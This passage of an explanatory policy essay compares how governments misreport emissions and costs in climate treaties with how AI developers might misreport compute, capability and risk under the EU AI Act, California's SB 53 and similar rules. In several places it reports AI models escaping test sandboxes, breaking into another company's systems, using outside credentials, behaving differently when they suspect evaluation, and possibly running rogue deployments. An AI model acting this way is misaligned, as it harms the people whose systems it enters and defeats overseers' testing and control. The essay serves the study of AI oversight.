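Cost estimates also depended on the assumed speed of the transition. The EIA assumed that energy users would start adjusting to the policy around 2005 and that some workers would lose their jobs. Its estimated GDP loss falls from 4.2% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2020 as the economy adapts. In the Pacific Northwest model, companies and consumers start adjusting in 2001. The EIA thought this model exaggerated how easily they could change their habits and equipment within a decade.

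The United States never joined the treaty, so neither side's cost estimate could be tested, but one important input, the EIA's emissions forecast, could be. The EIA expected energy emissions of 1,791 million tons of carbon in 2010 without the treaty, and actual emissions were about 1,520 million. Reaching the EIA's strictest target of 1,250 million would therefore have required a cut about half as large as the agency expected. In the simple example above, halving the cut reduces its cost by three-quarters. The recession of 2008–2009 and cheap natural gas explain much of the error, and the EIA would not have gained an easier target by forecasting too high.

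### The price of staying in a treaty

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below 1990 levels but let them rise. When it announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would mean sending $14 billion abroad, or $1,600 per Canadian family. He was using the figure to defend the withdrawal, since it was too late to negotiate a lighter target.

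This claim is easier to check than a claimed loss of GDP, because it is a number of tonnes multiplied by a price. Canada exceeded its limit by roughly 150 Mt a year, or 750 Mt over five years, so $14 billion implies a price of nearly $19 a tonne. UN-approved credits cost around €5 at the time and less than €1 by the end of 2012. Canadian purchases would have pushed the price up, but Russia and Ukraine had far more spare units than Canada needed, so the $14 billion figure looks too high. Kent's other objection, that the payment would do nothing for the climate, was a fair description of buying hot air.

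In June 2017, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He said that complying with it could lead to 2.7 million lost jobs by 2025 and close to $3 trillion in lost GDP by 2040. The figures came from a study that NERA Economic Consulting wrote for two business groups, the American Council for Capital Formation and the US Chamber of Commerce.

NERA objected that the administration had used its results selectively and that the study was not a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement. The study left out the benefits of avoiding climate change and assumed that emission limits would keep tightening until mid-century, although the US pledge ran only to 2025. The United States had written that pledge itself and faced no penalty for missing it. The study therefore estimated the cost of one possible set of domestic policies, which the agreement did not require.

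### Pledges that depend on finance

Donors could overpay for a pledge that depends on foreign money if the country overstates its BAU emissions and the cost of cutting them. Suppose a country reports BAU emissions of 100 Mt and promises to cut them by 10% on its own, or by 25% with foreign support. Donors appear to be paying for the last 15 Mt. If true BAU is 85 Mt, the country meets its own promise without doing anything, and donors are paying for a cut of only 10 Mt. At a claimed cost of $50 a tonne, they would pay $750 million for the supposed 15 Mt, while the actual 10 Mt would cost $300 million at a true cost of $30 a tonne.

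Developing countries request very large sums. The decision that governments adopted in Baku in November 2024 put the costed needs in these countries' pledges at $5.1 trillion to $6.8 trillion up to 2030, or $455 billion to $584 billion a year. It set a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. The UN climate secretariat's 2025 total was lower, at $1.97 trillion, but it covered only 64 pledges, so it does not show that needs have fallen.

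Such totals can be too low as well as too high, because governments give no cost estimate for many of the needs they list. Governments also often report total investment rather than the cost of abatement. A solar farm might cost $100 million and be built instead of a coal plant that would have cost $80 million. The extra investment is $20 million, and savings on coal could eventually repay it. But a government that cannot borrow cheaply may still need help to raise the full $100 million. Donors can check the solar farm's price against recent contracts more easily than they can check whether the country would have built it anyway.

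A government seeking money to cut emissions does not always gain by claiming high costs. If a fund chooses the projects with the cheapest proposed emissions cuts, applicants have a reason to understate their costs.

### Predicted and actual costs

In the version of their study published in 2000, Harrington and colleagues compared cost predictions for 28 ordinary regulations, mostly American environmental and workplace-safety rules, with what happened later. The agencies' predictions of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. An agency that wants to regulate should, if anything, prefer low estimates, so the overestimates are hard to explain as agency strategy.

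The 1999 version is more detailed and covers 25 rules. It counts a prediction as accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of the prediction or within the agency's own error range.

| Prediction | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution reduced | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The first row partly explains the last one. Some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. For example, companies spent far less than predicted on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. For the two main federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the estimated cost per unit was too high for six rules, too low for six and about right for seven.

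The agencies overestimated unit costs more often for policies that use prices or tradable permits, doing so for seven out of eight. Before the United States introduced sulphur dioxide trading, industry predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 allowances cost about $150. Scrubbers, which remove the gas from power-station smoke, captured about 95% of it instead of the expected 80% to 85%. Engineers found that some old boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, although analysts had assumed a limit of 5%.

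In one case, regulators considering a strict limit on a pesticide residue in cattle expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows.

This record is not a random sample, because few people study costs after a rule takes effect and economists are especially interested in market-based policies. Industry protests can also delay a rule, which gives companies time to find cheaper methods, so the original estimate might have been right if the rule had taken effect at once. Still, by 2011 at least ten surveys had compared predicted costs with later estimates, and in every survey most of the predictions were too high. Some of these surveys share examples, so they are not all independent tests.

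Companies' strategic exaggeration could also inflate an honest agency's estimates, because regulators get most of their information from the companies they regulate. A 1980 study by the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared the Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of spending on pollution control with industry's. The agency's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high and were more often too high. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The difference between the agency's and industry's errors is a better measure of strategic exaggeration than industry's total error, though Harrington and colleagues doubt that the study's data were good enough for firm conclusions.

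Forecasts of solar power costs were even further off. In 2022, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford reported on 2,905 projections from the kind of model that climate researchers use. On average, the projected fall in cost between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and no projection was above 6% a year. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. Most of the modellers had nothing to gain from making solar power look expensive. A government that used their figures in a pledge in 2010 would have greatly overstated its costs in good faith.

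### When low estimates pay

People who want approval for a project often underestimate its cost. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's infrastructure between the 1920s and the 1960s, reportedly did so deliberately. Once construction had started, he raised the estimate, often several-fold, and legislators had little choice but to pay. Harrington and colleagues also cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, where local officials underestimated costs and overestimated passenger numbers. Federal subsidies favoured expensive rail systems over buses, so optimistic figures helped the cities get money.

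Regulators sometimes underestimate costs too. The Environmental Protection Agency substantially underestimated the cost of its vehicle inspection programme, partly because it expected repairs to reduce emissions much more than they did. This looks more like a technical mistake than a strategy, although the agency wanted the programme and so had a reason to underestimate its cost.

Companies can gain by overstating or understating the cost of cutting emissions, depending on the policy. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1977 analysis by the economist Evan Kwerel, in which companies that claim high costs can expect more permits if the regulator plans to issue tradable ones. If the regulator instead plans to charge a fee for each tonne of pollution, companies do better by claiming low costs, so that it thinks a small fee is enough. Kwerel showed that a suitable combination of permits and fees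 can make honest reporting the best choice.

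## AI obligations that rest on what developers and states declare

Several AI rules become stricter when a model passes a threshold of size, capability or risk, and the developer is usually the first to judge whether it has. Governments in climate talks gain from reporting high emissions, but an AI developer mostly gains from reporting low figures, because a smaller or safer model brings fewer duties. But a high estimate of compliance costs helps anyone who wants lighter rules.

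The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026. "Compute" means the number of calculations that go into training a model.

| Rule | What the developer declares | What a low declaration saves | Who can check | Maximum fine for a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute, or reasons why a large model is not among the most advanced | Risk assessment, incident reports, security duties | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
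| EU code of practice | That a model is as safe as an earlier one | Outside evaluation, published summaries | European Commission | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Compute, revenue, its own risk assessments | Published framework, regular risk summaries | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same | New state office, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
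| Company frameworks | Whether a model has reached a dangerous capability | Stricter safeguards, delays | Whoever the company invites | None, unless a law applies |

### Counting compute for the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will.

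The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this duty. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the main changes, which include later deadlines for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing. The Commission can change the compute threshold, and it made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

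The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate compute before the main training run begins. One accepted method multiplies four numbers:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 60 days on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion calculations a second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ calculations and the company must notify. At 35%, the total is 0.90 × 10²⁵ and it doesn't have to. Nobody knows the exact percentage in advance, and an engineer could defend either figure.

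The guidelines accept any estimate that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so an estimate of 0.95 × 10²⁵ is compatible with actual compute of up to 1.24 × 10²⁵. A provider that expects 1.2 × 10²⁵ but records 0.95 × 10²⁵ is breaking the rule, but the number alone would not reveal the breach. A provider whose estimate falls just below the threshold files nothing, so the Commission never sees the figure unless it asks.

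A low forecast may only delay notification, though, because providers have to keep monitoring their compute and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold. By then there are chip logs and electricity bills, which an inspector can check much more easily than a forecast.

Providers can also stay under the threshold by following the counting rules. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). A company could spend 3 × 10²⁵ calculations on a parent and 0.5 × 10²⁵ on the smaller model, then sell only the smaller one, which is below the threshold. The Commission could still classify the smaller model as a systemic risk because of what it can do. Andrš (2026) argues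 in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases, which could include the parent.

Fines apply to negligent as well as deliberate breaches, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion (3%) and €15 million for one with a turnover of €50 million (30%). Small companies therefore face the largest fines relative to turnover, and they are also the most likely to be near the compute threshold. The leading developers' models are so far above it that no plausible accounting would bring them below. There is no documented case of a provider understating its compute to avoid notifying.

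### Arguing that a large model is not dangerous

A provider above the threshold can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a provider could truthfully say in 2027 that a model that was among the best in 2025 no longer meets it, even if the model hasn't changed.

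Under the guidelines, providers should submit benchmark scores, which can be forecasts if training is unfinished. A provider that wants an exemption has a reason to allow the model only one attempt at each problem and no tools, because these limits usually lower its score. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, training data and expected tools, which would help its staff spot an unrepresentative test.

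Providers have little to gain from a weak argument under this procedure. They have to prove their case, whereas in the Polish emissions dispute the burden of proof was on the Commission. Their duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as a reason for exemption, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs someone to maintain them. If the Commission later learns that it relied on misleading information, it can reverse its decision. No provider is publicly known to have won an exemption with false results.

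The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses depend even more on what providers declare, because they cover systems according to their intended purpose, which the provider states. A company selling software that ranks job applicants might seek the exemption for preparatory work by saying that the software only prepares a human decision. Under draft guidance that Mayer Brown summarises, that exemption would not cover a specific recommendation or evaluation. A provider that markets a tool for general use without excluding high-risk uses would also come under the high-risk rules. Those rules apply to recruitment and similar uses only from December 2027, so there is no record yet of how honestly companies classify their products.

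### The first checks in Brussels

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that only 36 people would start this work. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

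The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the questions covered protection against model theft, monitoring after release and how much access developers give to outside evaluators. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law.

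The copyright questions came after Euractiv found that many providers had published only cursory information about their training data, or none, though the Act requires them to publish a summary. A wrong number in a complete declaration is much harder to detect than a missing declaration.

Incident reports also come from the developer. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. An attack on another company would have been difficult to hide, so the notification is little evidence of whether developers would report an incident that affected only their own systems. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

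### Models declared "similarly safe"

Most of the leading providers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter normally requires providers to have their models tested by independent outside evaluators (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). A provider can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It can then also skip publishing a summary of its risk report (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

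To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must know of no change in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. This rule is sensible for minor updates, because a company that releases a slightly cheaper version of a model every month would learn very little from twelve full evaluations a year.

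This arrangement is weak because the provider runs the quick tests and judges which differences matter, knowing that finding its model similarly safe will spare it the outside evaluation most likely to prove it wrong. Small differences could also add up. If each of ten models is 2% more capable than the one before and the provider treats each difference as negligible, the last is about 20% more capable than the first. The Commission can prevent this by requiring every comparison to be with a model that has had a full evaluation. A provider can also go without outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones and fails to find any. No source documents a false claim of similar safety.

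### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easier to check than the number of calculations because accountants and tax authorities already examine it.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to publish their risk assessments for new models, and to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Developers must therefore be truthful about whether an outside evaluation took place, but they don't have to arrange one.

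About every three months, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Legislators originally planned to make these assessments public but decided to keep the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Outside researchers therefore cannot compare the summaries with what they know about the models. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

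SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The exemption protects honest mistakes, which are bound to be common in a new field. It also protects a developer that picks the most convenient of several reasonable assumptions, unless someone can show that the developer didn't believe that assumption. Such proof is most likely to come from employees. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Contractors lost this protection during the bill's passage.

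New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has declared anything under it yet. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office could develop the expertise to question their risk assessments if the state hires qualified staff.

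### When the developer judges its own model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that ties safeguards to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company designs the tests, runs them and decides whether the model has reached a threshold. A company may still choose the less convenient answer. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but applied them because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

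In February 2026, Fortune reported an allegation by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high", and the group argued that the company's own framework then required extra safeguards against the model undermining human control. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it did not believe this model could do. On that reading, OpenAI's duty depended on two capabilities, both of which it assessed itself. The allegation does not prove that OpenAI made a false declaration, but a clearer framework would have made the dispute easier to settle.

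In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. The company had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Help Net Security reported that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But its outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

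The UK government's AI Security Institute found the same problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that a pre-release version considered the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For example, a model might misbehave 3% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, they will show misbehaviour in about 4% of cases. If it is suspicious only 10% of the time in real use, it will misbehave in about 27% of cases there.

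Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves this differently when it isn't suspicious. The institute's result doesn't contradict the "low" rating, and Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, so there is no evidence of misdeclaration, but the rating is less certain than the 3.1% figure makes it look. An outside tester can't remove that uncertainty just by repeating the company's tests, because the model may recognise those too.

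### Access for outside testers

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models and much of what they know about those models. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety.

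Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public record does not show who is right, nor does it establish that OpenAI gave METR false information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, researchers who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less. SB 53's whistleblower channels might not help, because they lead to public authorities and colleagues, not private evaluators.

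Governments have promised outside testing only in general terms. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported. A company that considers testing inappropriate can skip it without making a false statement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

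The Paris Call also doesn't tie a country's duties to any figure it reports, such as its total computing power. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes somewhat closer, because each country that joins must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures". A government can lighten its obligations by choosing the second option, but the choice is public and doesn't depend on a hidden fact that the government could misreport.

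### What AI rules are said to cost

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed AI Act, estimated that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It took its main cost figures from a study done for the European Commission. Three of the study's researchers, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*.

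The study's researchers objected that the think tank had applied their figures too widely. They had put the extra cost at up to 17% of spending on a system, but only for high-risk systems, and only where a company was not already doing any of the required work. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If the think tank's €31 billion estimate treats all AI spending as high-risk, counting only that share reduces it to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion, before deducting the cost of work companies would have done anyway.

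The think tank also warned that a small company with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. That figure is close to the sum of the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, about €330,000, and a year's maintenance at €71,400. A start-up without such a system might have to pay for one, but a maker of medical devices probably has one already, so its extra cost would be much lower. Both sides used the same study, and their figures differed mostly because they made different assumptions about companies' normal practice.

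Nobody can yet say which estimate was closer, because most of the high-risk rules have not taken effect. Politicians and companies have been able to quote the larger one for five years.

The Commission now makes its own cost claims in favour of lighter rules. In November 2025, it said its proposed digital simplification package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Only part of that saving would come from AI rules, because the package also covered data protection and cybersecurity, and "up to" means the total could be much smaller. The Commission had a reason to prefer a high number, since it was trying to persuade governments and the European Parliament to pass the amendments. The estimate may still be right, but company accounts will not show the saving because they do not record avoided spending.

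## Which climate lessons apply to AI

Europe could correct inflated figures once four conditions held at the same time. Companies measured their emissions every year, and independent verifiers checked the totals. Companies had to hand in an allowance for every tonne each April, so a false figure cost money. The European Commission had its own model of what each country would need and the legal power to reject a country's plan.

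Correction worked less well when one of these four conditions was missing. In 2004 the European Commission had no verified emissions data, and under the Paris Agreement nobody can reject a pledge. The inference that these conditions made the difference rests on a few cases and may be wrong, but it is still a better guide to AI than the observation that climate change and AI are both global problems.

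| Condition | EU emissions | Training compute | Capability | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered quantity | Yes | Yes, but usually by the developer | Partly, through test scores | No |
| Regular settlement | Every year | Possible after each training run | Partly, as users discover what a model can do | No |
| Reviewer with its own model | European Commission | Possible, from chips and electricity use | A few state and private testers | Only rival judgements |
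| Authority to act | Could reject a plan | Strongest in the EU | Strongest in the EU | Strongest in the EU, but hard to use |

### Training compute

Compute is the closest AI counterpart to emissions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that developers can measure it easily, even before they build a model, and that outsiders can verify it. They consider its link to capability and risk the most important feature for regulation, and perhaps the most controversial.

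A verifier has to establish that a developer used its declared chips as it claimed and has no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, which rely on features built into chips, devices attached to them, or people. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation. The technical methods will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make much more progress.

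Some of that research has begun. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached an outside sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded it doing permitted work. A program trained only on these recordings then flagged almost all hidden training, with very few false alarms. The model was small, and nobody tailored a disguise to this detector. Kimpson also found that the check can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the original recordings. This resembles the base-year problem, because a company that can influence the reference period can make a later excess look normal.

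Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a less intrusive check, a power meter for a whole data centre. The meter detected nearly all undisguised training, and the only disguise that worked made training much more expensive. Other computing work whose power use has a similar rhythm can also trigger the meter, and the study had no measurements from a real data centre. So far, outside metering has worked on one chip and in simulation, and its use in an international agreement is still only a proposal.

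Undeclared chips are a bigger problem, because a data centre may be easier to hide than a steelworks. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can find most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, which assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

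At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, and 1,000 would need less than ten months. So a developer could cross the threshold at a site that satellites would probably miss. (This calculation is not Koopmanschap and Barten's.) Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors can confirm how many chips a site has, but that progress in training across several sites may make even small sites useful for a large run.

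Governments would do better to track chips from the factory onward. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

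Compute has no equivalent of the April deadline for handing in allowances, but a regulator could require a final compute total and the chip logs after each training run, then compare the total with its own estimate from chip numbers and electricity use. Even a perfectly accurate total would not show how dangerous a model is, because two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in what they can do, whereas a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that checking compliance with a technical limit doesn't establish that the limit addresses the risk.

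### Capability

A model's test score depends on how hard the tester tries, so it is closer to a lower bound on the model's capability than to a meter reading. This makes it easier to understate the capability than to overstate it.

The nearest equivalent to the Commission's emissions model is probably the testing programme of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in two years, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It can compare a developer's results with its own, but as a research organisation it cannot overrule the developer's declaration.

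Private evaluators now have more access than they used to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to a wide range of unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop.

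The companies had no right to approve the whole report, but they could redact their own unpublished information. Until they had approved some of that information for release, they could also leave without public notice. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. By contrast, a cement works in the European emissions system could not quietly leave because it disliked what the verifier was finding.

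Measurements of AI capabilities also go out of date quickly. Polish plants emitted almost the same amount in 2008 as in 2005, so a three-year-old emissions figure was still nearly right, but METR expected its finding about rogue deployments to change substantially within months. A regulator that tests models once a year, as the EU does with emissions, could be judging models that the developer has already replaced.

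Test results are less informative when models suspect they are being tested, and nobody has a reliable way to correct for this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema complains that Anthropic measured how often its latest model treats a situation as a test but gave little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour. AISI also reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor in several ways.

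### Catastrophic risk

A regulator cannot measure afterwards what the risk of a catastrophe was. Suppose a developer declares a risk of 0.1% a year and a critic thinks it is 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the developer is right and 95.1% if the critic is. A regulator that initially thought both equally likely to be right would still give the critic a 49% chance after five years without a catastrophe. By contrast, one year of verified emissions was enough to make Poland's request look implausible.

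Outsiders can still check the argument behind a declaration. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

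Similarly, the EU courts in the Polish case asked the Commission to examine the other side's data and explain what was wrong with them. But METR cannot reject a risk report, and what it can publish depends on its agreement with the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a later Anthropic report for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

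In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

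That is a reasonable concern, but the public still has to take METR's word, whereas anyone could check the Commission's emissions figures against published data for individual plants. Better access gives the evaluator the information it needs, but it does not let others check the evaluator's work or give the evaluator any authority. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that promise does not oblige them to accept the findings.

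### Incentives that point in opposite directions

Unlike governments in climate talks, AI developers facing a safety rule usually gain from reporting low figures, but investors reward high ones. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) note in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that calling a company an AI company can attract large investments even if it does not develop AI. A subsidy for advanced AI would give developers a similar reason to exaggerate.

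A regulator could use this by comparing what a developer tells investors with what it declares under safety rules. If a company advertised expert-level performance in biology but declared that its model was no help to biologists, the regulator could ask it to explain the difference. The comparison has limits, because marketing claims are vague and a model can be good at one part of biology and poor at another. Following Kwerel's combination of permits and fees, a regulator could go further and tie a benefit and a duty to the same reported number, so that a developer that misreports it gains on one but loses on the other. This is speculative, since nobody has designed such a scheme for AI.

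Which way companies are tempted to misreport depends more on the rule than on the technology. Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits for the computation that companies use to run their models, to save energy and help smaller competitors. They describe two common ways of giving out free permits. Under "grandfathering", a company receives permits for a fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 90%, a company gets 90 extra permits for every extra 100 units of computation it uses in the base period, so AI companies would have the same reason to inflate their baselines as European factories had. Under "benchmarking", which the EU has used for industry since 2013, companies get no extra permits for past waste. However, the regulator has to define a unit of output, which is much harder for a chatbot's answers than for tonnes of steel.

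### The gain from declaring just below a threshold

Suppose a safety duty begins at a declared score of 70 on a capability test, and that complying with it costs €20 million in evaluations, security and delay. A developer whose model scores 74 saves the €20 million by declaring 69. If the regulator audits a declaration with probability p, always discovers the truth and imposes a fine F, honesty is the better choice when:

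p × F > saving

With a fine of €300 million, the EU maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the regulator has to audit just over one declaration in 15. With a fine of €15 million, auditing every declaration would not be enough, because the developer could pay the fine and still be €5 million ahead. Deterrence is stronger if a developer that is caught also has to carry out the duty it avoided. It then pays the fine and loses the saving, so the condition becomes p × (F + 20) > 20.

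| Fine (€ million) | Audit rate needed, fine only | Audit rate needed if the duty also applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rate is enough | 95% |
| 15 | No rate is enough | 57% |
| 100 | 20% | 17% |
| 300 | 6.7% | 6.3% |

Real audits will miss some false declarations. If they catch only half of those they examine, the regulator has to audit twice as many declarations, or 13% instead of 6.7% at the largest fine.

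Honest developers can also end up below the threshold. If repeated tests of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, about one honest developer in 20 with a true score of 74 would measure 69 or less. A developer that ran the test five times and reported only the lowest result would report 69 or less 22% of the time without fabricating anything. Requiring developers to submit every result would prevent this, but the regulator would still need to allow for chance variation, and a dishonest developer could understate its score within that allowance without being detected.

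A gradual duty would make it less rewarding to understate a score near the threshold. If the cost rose by €1 million for each point above 54, the model scoring 74 would still cost its developer €20 million, but declaring 69 would save only €5 million. However, every developer above 54 would gain a little by understating its score, including those nowhere near 70. Regulators could look for a suspicious cluster of scores just below a threshold, but this check works best with many declarations. The EU system covered about 11,400 plants, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

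### What other writers take from climate treaties

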